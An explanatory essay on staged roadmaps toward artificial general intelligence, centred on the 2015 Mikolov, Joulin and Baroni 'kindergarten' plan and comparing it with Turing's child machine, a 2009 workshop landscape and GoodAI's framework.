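# Roadmaps to machine intelligence, and whether fixed staged plans for reaching AGI mislead research

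## What a staged plan for machine intelligence claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do, or learn to do, most of the intellectual work that people can do. Some researchers think it helps to fix the intermediate steps toward AGI in advance. They have drawn up roadmaps, which are ordered sets of intermediate targets meant to lead from present machines to AGI. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) proposed one of them. Others think that such plans misdirect research.

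### How present machines learn

Almost all current AI is machine learning, in which engineers write a program that adjusts itself on data instead of writing out the rules for a task. The program is usually a neural network, a large set of simple connected units with a number, called a weight, on each connection. During training, the network takes an example input, such as a photograph, and produces an output. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly so that the next output is closer to the right one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first layers of an image network can come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to combine these into faces or objects, without anyone coding either step by hand.

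Reinforcement learning trains a system without a list of right answers. The system acts, a reward signal scores the result, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward can come from people who rate the outputs or from an automatic check, such as whether a proof is correct. If the reward comes only at the end of a long task, an untrained system may never receive it and so have nothing to learn from. This is a practical reason for a roadmap to start with easier tasks.

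Generalisation is success on cases that were not in the training data. A system can get every training example right by storing the answers and still fail on new ones, so researchers test it on examples they have held back. If test questions get into the training data, which Bengio and colleagues call data contamination, the scores come out too high.

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then usually train it further, with examples and rewards, to follow instructions and solve problems. The first and largest stage of training involves little progression from easy skills to hard ones, since easy and hard text are more or less mixed together.

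### The disputed goal

The definition of AGI given above is a working one, and researchers dispute all the candidates. Bengio and colleagues require more, namely a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores machines from 0% to 100% with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. In 2018 OpenAI described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists this definition in a table with some eighteen others. It also cites press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI arrives when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI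 series of puzzle tests, judges a system by how efficiently it picks up skills that nobody designed or trained it for, so on his view a machine could do very well at many familiar jobs and still not qualify.

These differences change whether a given machine counts as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He judged it against five families of definition, using the same evidence from 2024 and 2025 for each. The claim passed only under the family that counts task performance. It did not pass under three others, and it could not be judged under the economic family without data on how much labour the systems had replaced. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so another reader might score an entry or two differently.

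Machines have improved, but people still disagree about whether any of them is AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally AGI was here, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the aim and workings of unfamiliar environments by acting in them, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The organisation that runs ARC-AGI-3 had cautioned that even a full score should not count as proof of AGI.

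Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, remarks that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while today's systems still lack essential faculties by others. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, holds that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet first. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objected months before Astra that announcements of AGI confuse benchmark scores with real-world flexibility.

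Nobody can check whether a roadmap's steps lead to its goal until someone defines what would count as reaching it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this lack of definition underspecification, and argue that it makes claims about the goal impossible to refute.

### Milestones, forecasts and benchmarks

Roadmaps came to AI from industrial planning, where they are usually drawn as charts. According to IEEE's *Roadmaps (technology Planning)*, most show time on the horizontal axis and use arrows or bars to mark which elements must come before others. Each intermediate target is a milestone and needs a test for whether anyone has reached it. *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the roadmap of the company GoodAI, has five stages of development, each of which defines the end state of a milestone.

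Forecasts and benchmarks can be mistaken for milestones. A forecast is a prediction of what will happen and when, and it need not include a plan for bringing it about. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks that researchers use to compare systems.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils, can be used as a benchmark, in a forecast or as a milestone. One year's problems and marking scheme make a benchmark. "An AI system will reach gold-medal standard by the end of 2025" is a forecast, and a correct one, since systems from Google and OpenAI reached that standard in 2025. A plan to reach gold-medal standard and then go on to unsolved research problems makes the same result a milestone, because it is now a step towards something else. The forecast can come true even if the plan is a bad one, because reaching gold-medal standard doesn't show whether work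 on Olympiad problems builds the skills that research needs, or whether a team that ignored the contest would have got to research sooner.

### Four claims

A staged plan can make four separate claims about its milestones, and they are easy to run together.

1. Necessity: every route to the goal passes through each of the milestones.
2. Order: the given sequence is the right one, because the earlier milestones make the later ones possible or at least much easier.
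3. Sufficiency: whoever has reached all the milestones has reached the goal, or has only routine work left.
4. Dates: each milestone will fall by the time stated.

None of these claims follows from the others, and they fail in different ways. A single machine that reaches the goal without passing some milestone shows that the milestone is not necessary. The order is in doubt if researchers reach a later milestone before an earlier one. It is also wrong if going straight for the later milestone would have cost less, but this is much harder to find out because few people fund both attempts. The decisive test of sufficiency comes only after researchers reach the last milestone, when the money has already been spent. Checking the dates requires only a calendar and a clear description of the event.

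Actual plans make only some of these claims. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a theoretical work, lists milestones for an AGI that could run on a real computer with limited power and storage. One is scalability, meaning that the system's performance rises or falls smoothly as its resources grow or shrink. The text calls every milestone essential but puts them in no particular order and says the list is incomplete, so it claims necessity without order or sufficiency. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) also claims necessity. It argues that any plausible AGI would depend on certain intermediate capabilities, that these are not yet good enough, and that pursuing AGI directly is therefore premature under any definition. Mikolov and colleagues claim an order between levels and, with a hedge, sufficiency, but they put no dates on their milestones.

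The kind of roadmap Levin and Maas (2020) describe in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* mainly claims that its parts are sufficient to reach the goal. They ask when a government could reach AGI quickly by spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. They argue that money alone would not have been enough in 1932. Even 40% of American GDP would probably not have produced a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to divide up the problem. By 1942 physicists did know, so the project could work on enrichment, metallurgy and explosive lenses at the same time. Order matters less in such a plan because the gain comes from working on the parts in parallel, but the planners need some assurance that the solved parts will add up to a bomb. Levin and Maas thought it most likely that AI had no such roadmap in 2020. They also allowed that one might never appear,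 because a single unexpected discovery could complete the job first.

A sufficiency claim can rest on a single milestone. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that has mastered language could go on to master everything else. Other predictions give a date but no steps, so even a research director who fully believed them could not use them to decide what to fund. For example, Aguilera Briones quotes surveys of experts in which the median answer was 2047 for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

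A careful planner may want to fall back on a weaker version of the first claim, that the milestone lies on one good route, though other routes may exist. This version is easier to believe, and it gives a funder less reason to turn away a team that wants to try something else.

A plan is fixed if the people who run it do not revise it when results come in. Defenders of roadmaps can answer nearly every complaint by saying that a sensible team would change the plan, and often the reply is fair. But a plan that changes after every surprise does not hold to any of the four claims for long. It becomes a list of current best guesses, which hardly anyone objects to. Most real plans probably fall somewhere in between, so part of the dispute is about how much contrary evidence a team should see before revising its plan.

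### The two sides, and what could decide between them

Defenders of staged plans argue that general intelligence is too large a goal to work on directly. A team can instead take a small task with a clear test, compare its result with those of other teams, and build the next task on that one. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* describes its position as opposition to shortcuts rather than to AGI.

The argument that prescribed milestones mislead research is that people who write a roadmap have not yet reached its goal, so they are guessing at the steps, and other people then work to meet those guesses even when they are wrong. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object more fundamentally to AGI itself as the field's single goal. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals, by many possible paths.

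Several kinds of evidence bear on whether fixed staged plans mislead research, and each is limited. Theorists can prove that a search which follows a score will get stuck under certain assumptions, but the proof doesn't show whether AI research meets them. Experimenters can repeatedly run a program that searches a small artificial world, with and without a target, but a scientific field is very different from such a program because its members read each other's papers, change their minds and apply for grants. A public trial of one roadmap's tasks gives direct evidence about that roadmap but only weak evidence about others.

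Histories of large planned programmes involve real scientists and real budgets, but each programme happened only once, with no matching programme run without the plan for comparison. Old forecasts are the easiest evidence to score, but they mostly test the fourth claim. The stages that AI companies publish are the most current evidence, though the companies write them with investors in mind.

Large language models came out of a field with no agreed roadmap. If they are general, or nearly so, their arrival is evidence that any milestone they skipped was unnecessary. But there is no comparable field that agreed on a plan in 2015 and kept to it, so it is unknown whether following a plan would have produced the same result sooner, later or not at all.

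## The 2015 roadmap of Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni

Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni proposed a staged plan on 25 November 2015. All three worked at Facebook AI Research, and Baroni also worked at the University of Trento. Mikolov was known for his work at Google on word2vec, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result closest to the numbers for "queen". According to TU Delft's interview with him, *Uncovering the Pioneering Journey of Word2Vec and the State of AI Science*, he moved to Facebook in 2014.

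Before the 2015 paper, Mikolov had written an early version of the plan in an unpublished 2013 manuscript, *Incremental learning of algorithms*, which several research groups had discussed. Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni revised the paper in February 2016, changing some passages about how strictly to follow the plan. Springer published it in 2018 in the proceedings of a 2016 conference on computational linguistics.

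### Small versions of the whole machine

The paper begins by criticising how AI researchers choose their problems. For decades, most had worked on narrow, practical tasks because building a general machine in one go looked too hard. Mikolov and colleagues argue that this work does not add up to a general machine. For example, a speech recogniser of 2015 could not start translating speech when told to, and a programmer had to build that ability by hand.

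Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni propose that researchers first write down the properties the finished machine must have, and then build very simple machines that already have all of them. Even the earliest machine should work as a complete intelligent system, though it can do very little. Researchers can then test at every stage whether the machine learns from what it is told. If they instead built vision, speech and reasoning separately and joined them later, they could not test the whole until the end.

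The two required properties are communication and learning. People must be able to tell the machine what they want and understand its answers, and natural language is the easiest way for them to do this. Language also gives the machine access to most of what people have written down, from mathematics treatises to cookery books. Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni want a machine that a newcomer to cancer research could ask for the most promising direction and a place to start, and are not much interested in one that looks up the density of gold. The machine they want would read the literature, ask about the newcomer's skills and available time, and perhaps do some research of its own.

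The machine has to learn because nobody can foresee every situation in which it will have to help. Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni think the main flaw of early AI was the belief that people could program intelligence largely by hand. They want the machine to learn as easily as a person with similar prior knowledge, so once it has mastered addition, it should pick up subtraction easily. It also needs a goal, which they want its users to control by giving rewards.

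The plan leaves out sight, touch and a body. Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni admit that this may hold the machine back, and suggest feeding it images as streams of bits if it does. They often compare the machine to a child but do not claim that the comparison is psychologically realistic. A child is born with many abilities that evolution supplied, while the machine starts with almost nothing and has to make up for those missing abilities in addition to learning what a child learns.

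### A world made of text

Training takes place in a simulation that Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni call a "kindergarten", which has three actors. The Learner is the system in training. The Teacher is a simple script that sets tasks, offers information and hands out rewards. It stores a small set of acceptable responses for each task and rewards only exact matches. The Environment is a second script, which works like an old text adventure game. It keeps track of a grid of cells containing walls, water and objects such as pears and mugs, but the Learner never sees a picture of them. The Learner sends "I move" and receives "you moved" or "you can't move" in return.

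The Environment accepts only a small set of exact commands, while the Teacher uses a looser and more ambiguous English. Much of the Learner's work is therefore translating the Teacher's English into those commands. Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni compare this to a programming language that turns instructions in ordinary words into machine code.

The Learner receives everything through one input channel and sends everything through one output channel, both of which carry only bits. A short prefix marks whether a message comes from the Teacher or the Environment, and the Learner must learn to put the right prefix on its own messages. It starts without built-in knowledge that some groups of bits are letters. At first it can recognise only reward, which it needs to learn at all. Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni accept that raw bits make the job harder, but they chose them so that the format would reveal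 nothing about the tasks ahead, and so that people, other machines or the Internet could later use the same channels.

A reward is either 1 or −1, and it usually comes only after the Learner has finished a task. Negative rewards steer it away from dead ends and damaging behaviour. The Learner tries to get the highest average reward over time, so it does better to solve a task quickly, even though a slow solution earns the same reward. Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni suggest measuring time by the clock, which also penalises long computation between actions. Rewards should become rarer as the Learner improves, and might stop altogether in its "adulthood". They hope that by then it will have found that curiosity is useful and will go on learning without rewards. The simulation includes periods with no set task, in which the Learner can explore or replay recent experience.

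### The levels in order

The Learner moves through levels, as in a game, and needs the skills from earlier levels to succeed in later ones. At the lowest level, it must find regularities in the bits, such as which patterns form characters and which characters form words. The Teacher rewards it for repeating single characters, then words, then longer strings, which it also learns to manipulate. Mikolov and colleagues believe these first skills are the building blocks of intelligence. They give no sample exchanges for these skills because bit strings are hard to read. Their examples begin once the Learner can handle text.

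Next the Learner learns to issue commands. The Teacher tells it to send "I move" to the Environment, and at first it produces random characters, addressed to nobody or to the wrong recipient. Eventually it copies out the Teacher's whole instruction, including the words "give order", and earns a reward because the copy contains the right command. After more trials it finds that the command alone is enough. Later the Teacher writes only "move and look", and the Learner has to produce the two separate commands itself. It could do all this without noticing what the commands do.

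The next tasks link words to their effects. For example, the Teacher orders "move, turn right and move". The Learner moves, turns right and runs into a barrier. It has translated every word correctly, but it gets no reward until it has made the second move.

Vaguer orders then push the Learner to generalise. Told to "turn and move", it finds that the Environment ignores "I turn", that turning left leads to a barrier, and that turning right works. Told to "pick an object", it tries the word "object", then "apple", then "pear", and only the last succeeds. Once it has learned to look first, it needs two commands instead of three, which raises its average reward per command. The advantage grows with the Learner's vocabulary. With a hundred possible objects, guessing would take about fifty tries on average, while looking and picking would still take two commands. The Learner should still remember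 how to guess, because it may have to pick something up in the dark.

To teach higher-level orders, the Teacher pairs a spelled-out version of a task with a short name for it. It first writes "move and move". The Learner sends "I move" twice, and the Environment confirms each move. The Teacher gives a reward of 1 and adds that this is called "move two times". Later it writes only "move two times", and the Learner earns another reward if it makes the same two moves. The Teacher then repeats both steps with three moves. If the Learner has grasped what "three times" means, and has not just stored another phrase, it should soon be able to turn left three times with little or no further training.

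"Find an apple" is harder to teach this way because an example can fit several meanings. The Teacher orders "move and look", and the Learner sees grass. The Teacher repeats the order, the Learner sees an apple, and the Teacher gives the reward and names the task "find an apple". The Learner could reasonably conclude that finding an apple means moving and looking exactly twice. It needs further examples of different lengths to learn to keep moving and looking until an apple appears, which programmers call an "until" loop. Getting an apple then combines finding it with picking it up. When the Teacher adds obstacles, walking straight ahead no longer works, and the Learner must either invent a better search or learn one from more examples.

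A random search can take very long, so the Learner also learns to ask for help. The Teacher first rewards it for repeating the question "how to find an apple" and following the directions it gets back: turn right, move twice, pick the apple. In later trials the Teacher doesn't prompt the question. The Learner could still find the apple by wandering, but it gets its reward much sooner if it asks.

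By the advanced levels, the Learner should have a stock of such procedures, including ways to find a path home, and be able to combine them for a task like finding somebody who will trade two apples for a banana. Finally, it learns to read ordinary text so that it can look things up on the Internet. The authors expect later tasks to be harder but need much less coaching, because the Learner will have more skills to combine. They remark that learning to use the web should take a person less time than learning to spell.

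The snowball effect is the most testable part of the plan, because researchers could count how many examples each new skill takes and see whether the number falls. The paper is much vaguer about the last steps. It works through the apples and pears line by line, but it has no sample exchange in which the Learner learns to read, and it simply assumes that somebody has taught the finished machine to use the Internet.

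In that picture the machine looks after Alice, an elderly woman who lives alone, although nobody programmed it for this job. Her son Bob asks it to make sure she gets an hour's exercise a day. She agrees to 15 minutes, so it finds her a yoga video of that length. When she mentions she is going out for groceries, it looks up typical walking speeds and the distances to nearby shops, and suggests one that is a round trip of about 45 minutes on foot.

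The revised paper adds a passage on the dangers of such machines. Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni grant that people might use them for dubious purposes, as with any advanced technology, but they expect AI to be a tool and blame science fiction for the idea of computers that take over for reasons of their own. They call discussion of an AI's "friendliness", meaning whether its aims would be safe for people, "premature". They expect that bringing basic intelligent machines up to human level will take years, if not decades, which would leave enough time to discuss any threat to humanity's existence. This timeline is a guess, and their only argument for it is the state of the technology at the time.

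### Keeping score

The roadmap evaluates Learners as they learn, without a separate training phase followed by a test on held-back examples. Its revised version compares Learners by the number of new tasks they complete in a fixed time, so that each failed attempt leaves less time for other tasks. A score based only on final performance would be the same for a Learner that needed three attempts and one that needed three million.

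The rule is meant to prevent systems from succeeding by memorisation. Suppose the task is to repeat any string of lower-case letters. A system that stores each question with its answer needs 26 entries for strings of one letter, 676 for two letters and about 141 trillion for ten. A system that has learned to store a string and read it back uses the same short procedure at every length. The two can perform equally well on a careless test, because a large table will often contain the test questions. Mikolov and colleagues expect the resources needed to memorise answers to grow exponentially as tasks become harder, until only a system that generalises can succeed.

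Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni hoped to run a public competition along these lines. Developers would have the full simulation for a limited time, and the organisers would then test their Learners on considerably different tasks. For example, the Teacher might speak a new language, or the Learner might have to buy and sell things without having encountered the rules of commerce before. In *CommAI*, Baroni, Joulin and colleagues (2017) later presented a platform for testing machines against requirements of this kind.

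This way of scoring set the roadmap apart from similar work. In 2015 Mikolov also helped write a set of question-answering tasks about simple made-up stories, scored by the number of correct answers to held-back questions. Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni argued in the roadmap that a good score on artificial questions is worth little unless the machine also learned quickly. DeepMind's program for Atari games, published the same year, used a single design for many games but learned each one separately, whereas the roadmap called for one Learner whose earlier tasks would help with its later ones.

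Counting new tasks depends on choosing the tasks well. A system that memorises will do well on tasks that are too close to the old ones, and every Learner will fail on tasks that are too far from them. Mikolov (2017), in the lecture slides *Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing*, describes a similar problem in training. Even a correctly built intelligent machine can fail to learn if the tasks get harder too quickly, and the project may miss its final goals if they get harder too slowly. When a Learner fails, the fault may therefore lie with the machine or with the sequence of tasks, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

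### Guesses about the machine itself

Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni do not present a design for the Learner, but they conjecture about what it would need, beginning with a long-term memory that stores skills as well as facts. A Learner that can search, pick things up, remember where home is and understand "one" and "two" should be able to find one apple and two bananas and bring them home without further training. Solving a new task by recombining skills already learned is called compositional learning. The Teacher might name the new skill "prepare breakfast", and the Learner would store it under that name for use in bigger tasks. The authors also treat the ability to learn as a set of skills in this memory, which the machine can extend.

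They believed that no existing technique, including their own, could do this. In *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, Joulin and Mikolov (2015) had studied simple sequences that a standard recurrent network, the usual kind of neural network for text at the time, cannot learn because they require counting or memorising. One example is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. They gave the network a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. According to the roadmap, such a network could learn to repeat a sequence backwards but not forwards. The stack also held only data, not learned procedures, so the network could not retrieve one procedure and build it into another.

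Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni are also convinced that the machine must be Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any procedure a computer can, given enough memory and time. Ordinary programming languages have this property, but a finite-state machine lacks it because its fixed number of internal states lets it distinguish only a limited number of strings. It may repeat short strings perfectly and still have no general method for repeating strings of any length. With enough examples, it can appear to have learned the rule, which is the same illusion the scoring is meant to expose.

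Lastly, they suggested that the machine should be made of simple units that work in parallel and grow in number as tasks require. Their inspirations included John von Neumann's cellular automaton, a grid of cells that follow simple local rules. A new unit could connect to the ones that produced it, so the machine's structure would come to reflect what it does, which they thought would help it learn. They considered a very large model of fixed size as an alternative, but doubted that a useful structure would arise in one. Large language models, which have a fixed number of weights, later followed roughly that approach.

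None of these conjectures depends on the order of the levels. A machine of fixed size might complete the levels as planned, or a growing machine might reach the goal without the tasks about apples and pears. Evidence against the conjectures therefore has little bearing on the order of the levels, and vice versa.

### Blocks World and the child machine

Artificial worlds had a bad reputation in AI because of what happened to an earlier one, built by Winograd. His *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971) described a program that conversed in English about a scene of toy objects, which it could move with a simulated hand. It answered questions, carried out orders and requested clarification when it could not interpret a sentence. According to *Winograd's SHRDLU*, a short summary of the work, Winograd thought the best way to try out elaborate theories of language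 was to build a working program with one limited subject.

Researchers abandoned the approach when such programs failed to scale up to real problems. Most of them concluded that systems should face the real world from the start, and Mikolov and colleagues openly disagree. They argue that the old programs failed because people had coded their knowledge by hand, so a bigger world required more coding than anyone could do. The Learner starts with almost no knowledge, and its simulation is meant to teach it how to learn. They compare this to primary school, where children practise arithmetic on artificial problems and later use it in real life.

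Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni also gave practical reasons for starting with a toy world. Researchers can make sure that every task has a solution, control how the tasks relate to each other and define success exactly. Starting with video would require far more equipment, and training even a simple model would be very slow. They thought a toy world was enough to show what the methods of the time could not do.

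This deals well with the complaint about hand-coding, but it does less to show that a way of learning acquired in a simulated world of apples and walls will work elsewhere. Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni say it should be "simple" to connect a successful Learner to people and the Internet. They give no evidence for this, and the claim that the levels lead close to general intelligence depends on it. The comparison with school pupils is weak support, because pupils live in the real world throughout their schooling.

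Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni acknowledge a large debt to the mathematician Alan Turing. In the paper that introduced the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, Turing (1950) proposed to build a program like a child's mind and educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. He considered teaching it partly by reward and punishment, but noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child having to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. The teacher therefore also needed an "unemotional" channel for giving orders in some language. The roadmap's Teacher has both rewards and language, and its directions to the apple save the Learner many unrewarded steps.

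Mikolov and colleagues overstate their main difference from Turing. They write that he expected people to program most of the child machine, and cite his estimate of sixty programmers working for fifty years. But that estimate was for programming an adult machine directly to play the imitation game. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need about fifty years to write the billion digits he thought the game might require. He found this too slow, and proposed the child machine as a quicker method. He was undecided about how much to build into the child, and mentioned both a very simple machine and one with a complete system of logic.

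Turing was also less committed to a particular route. He expected to try one child machine after another, test how well each learned, and keep the better ones, much as evolution does but faster. He suggested that machines could start with an abstract activity such as chess, or be given good sense organs and taught English as a child is. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

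### How firmly the authors hold to the plan

In the first version of the roadmap, Mikolov and colleagues called their vision "just one among many" and said that other approaches might also be valid, so they did not claim that machine intelligence could only be reached through their levels. They meant the levels to help programmers organise the tasks, not to act as "explicit roadblocks" for the Learner. They dropped both remarks in the revision.

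Within each level, the roadmap lets the Learner go through the tasks any number of times and find its own best path. Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni left this order open because they knew of no measure of difficulty that holds for every kind of learner. They contrast their plan, which concerns different tasks that build on each other, with curriculum learning, which Yoshua Bengio and three co-authors proposed in 2009 and which sorts the training examples for one task from easy to hard. But the lack of a general measure of difficulty also counts against fixing the order between levels, since people have to judge what is basic there too.

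Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni concede that a simulation could lead them to overrate phenomena that hardly matter in real life and neglect common ones. To correct this, they proposed in the first version to bring in reality "eventually", and in the revision "relatively soon". They say that experiments should decide when a Learner is ready to meet people.

The revision also introduced the firmest rule in the paper. Letting a machine interact with people before it can solve basic problems in the simulation would be pointless, the authors write, and "possibly even strongly misleading". They don't explain how it would mislead, but their warnings about memorisation suggest an answer. A system with enough stored examples could hold a passable conversation without being able to learn anything new from it, and researchers might mistake this for progress. Critics of staged plans worry instead that researchers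 will mistake success on artificial milestones for progress. Both dangers are real, and a rule against early contact with people guards against only the first. It also delays the interaction that would show whether the simulation emphasised the wrong things.

In his 2017 slides, Mikolov still defended the general method of setting an ambitious end goal and working towards it step by step. By the time of his interview with TU Delft, some years after he returned to the Czech Republic in 2020, he was more worried that researchers were all heading in the same direction. He said that minor improvements to shared code and the pressure to publish had locked the field in a "local optimum", where every small change makes things worse even though something much better lies further away. He wanted conferences to reward new ideas even when they did not beat the best scores. He was criticizing benchmarks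 and fashion and did not withdraw the roadmap, and he was still looking for models that grow more complex by themselves.

### Two outside readings

One early response was *On Creating Artificial Intelligence*, dated 13 December 2015, by Aidan Gomez, who later co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. Gomez welcomed the idea of teaching a machine to communicate first and compared it to the way infants learn. He agreed completely that a model should be able to grow, and thought it should also shrink to remove redundant parts. He saw no need for a programmer to fix its size in advance.

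Gomez proposed combining networks that each handle one kind of data into a larger network that would draw the overall conclusion. He also proposed a memory for unusual cases, so that the system could return to them later and decide whether they called for a new category or even a new sub-network. He was most struck by the free periods for exploration. He had never thought of curiosity as something an AI should have, and called this "an enormous oversight" on his part.

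He did not object to the staged order. He had read the first version, which gave the Learner more freedom to move between levels and did not yet warn against early contact with people. His post shows that the plan appealed to at least one capable newcomer, though he was responding to its ideas about learning and had no results to judge.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) reviewed the roadmap more critically in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, as part of a survey of proposed routes to human-level AI. They considered it the only proposal to describe a complete training process, from an untrained machine to one at work in the real world, and thought it had stayed fairly relevant despite several years of rapid progress. But they found it incomplete because it had no concrete proposals for the more challenging tasks, or for how the machine would acquire long-term memory and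 compositional learning. It also lacked a diagram of which abilities depend on which others. Without one, a research team that followed the early lessons closely would still have to work out for itself which later ones it could skip or reorder.

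## Other roadmaps and the general case for planning in stages

The general case for a roadmap does not depend on the levels that Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni chose. Other groups have proposed different stages on the way to AGI and explained why they think the field needs a shared plan.

### What a shared plan is good for

A plan lets researchers divide the work. *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, GoodAI's 2016 roadmap, treats each missing skill as a research problem and proposes to share these problems among the company's own teams, universities, students and hobbyists. No group then has to solve, or even understand, the whole of AGI.

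Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, put more weight on coordination. They thought that, technical difficulties aside, the greatest obstacle to AGI was the lack of a common framework for working together and comparing results. Nearly every project that gave its AI a real or simulated body had used a different body, so other groups usually could not repeat the experiments. Some leagues of RoboCup, a robot football contest, avoided this by requiring every team to use the same commercial robot and change only its software.

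Roadmaps can also help funders coordinate. Gruetzemacher and Paradice write in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, a 2019 conference paper, that organisations use technology roadmaps mainly to decide where to put resources, and that the Semiconductor Industry Association has used them to align goals across the chip industry. But chip makers were planning improvements to a product they already knew how to make.

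A plan also gives researchers a rough measure of progress. Adams and colleagues suggest that a system which did well on tasks covering a quarter of the abilities on their list, in several different settings, would count as interesting progress. Half would be very substantial progress, and at 90% its makers could claim to be almost there. They admit that this is not rigorous, but prefer it to having no measure.

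Finally, plans make disagreements visible. Rosa and Feyereisl, in *Consolidating the Search for General AI* (2016), want researchers to publish their roadmaps so that others can see where the plans branch and converge. Two teams may both say they are building AGI and learn only by comparing plans that one intends to start with vision and the other with logic.

Comparing roadmaps can be useful in this way even if all of them are wrong. Dividing the work is riskier, because if the planners have split the problem badly, dozens of teams may solve pieces that never fit together. The share of milestones reached measures progress only if the milestones are relevant to AGI.

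### The 2009 landscape

The paper by Adams and colleagues grew out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. Gruetzemacher and Paradice write in their survey of proposed routes that 13 researchers took part and that the organisers hoped for a series of milestones along an agreed path. But the group had no agreed starting point or destination.

Adams and colleagues took a practical goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, who wanted a general-purpose system that could learn, or be taught, any of the thousands of jobs that people do. They declined to set a finer measure because they thought human intelligence too varied for one. They noted that two people with similar overall ability can differ a great deal in particular skills, and that cognitive science has no complete list of the skills to measure. The workshop listed 14 broad areas, such as memory, planning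 and social interaction, to help people think up tasks, but Adams and colleagues wrote that this list was probably neither necessary nor sufficient.

They then drew a chart of how people develop from birth to adulthood. The vertical axis follows the psychologist Jean Piaget, whose four stages run from an infant's sensing and moving to a teenager's abstract reasoning. The horizontal axis follows Lev Vygotsky, who studied how children learn from other people and from the tools of their culture, such as books and calculators. A machine moves up the chart as its reasoning becomes more abstract, and to the right as it makes more use of people and cultural tools.

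On this chart they placed seven scenarios as milestones, each of which combines a set of tasks with an environment:

- General video-game learning: the system learns many games, including ones its makers did not know about, from the picture, the sound and the score.
- Preschool learning: a robot or simulated character plays and talks in a preschool.
- Reading comprehension: the system works through the school reading curriculum and takes the children's tests.
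- Story or scene comprehension: it retells a film in words, or a story as a film.
- School learning: it joins a real high-school class through a virtual classroom.
- The Wozniak test, after a remark by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak: a robot enters a stranger's house and makes coffee.
- Nilsson's employment test: the system can do the jobs that people do for pay.

The chart gives a direction but doesn't fix the order in which abilities should be developed. The workshop considered setting an order and decided against it because existing approaches to AGI took the abilities in radically different orders. Researchers in deep learning and developmental robotics often wanted perception and movement before language, while those who worked with logic preferred to begin with language and inference, so any single order would have favoured one camp. Some scenarios let a team fake the abilities its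 system lacks so that the camps can work at the same time. In the classroom scenario, for example, hidden staff may watch the pupils and describe the scene to the system if no program can.

Adams and colleagues also recognized that a team could game a long list of tasks by writing a narrow program for each one and a simple switch to choose between them. They recommended broad families of tasks in unfamiliar surroundings, which make this harder. For example, a system might have to work in any preschool, not just one the team knows in advance.

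The result disappointed the organisers. According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, the participants tended to argue for whichever roadmap suited their own research. The organisers ended up comparing AGI to a mountain with many routes up, and nobody at the bottom can tell which is easiest.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice estimated that by 2019, advances in video-game playing and language models had arguably covered more than half of the chart, with games alone accounting for 43.75%. They rightly warn against treating this as a realistic measure of progress toward AGI, since the figure is just an area on a diagram. The order of events is more informative, because language models had begun to manage elementary reading comprehension without going through anything like a preschool. If the workshop had made the stages of childhood a required sequence, it would have been wrong about language models.

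### GoodAI's stages and the AI Roadmap Institute

GoodAI did commit itself to an order. Marek Rosa, a video game developer, founded the company in 2014 with $10 million of his own money, according to its *About* page. The *Framework* describes intelligence as a search for solutions, and a skill as anything that narrows the search. A newborn would almost certainly fail to learn to get to the airport, but a child who has learned to crawl and then to walk has a better chance.

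GoodAI defends roadmaps on the same grounds, as shortcuts for researchers, who also cannot try every possible design. But the child in the example has parents who know the way to the airport, while researchers in 2016 had no one who knew the way to AGI.

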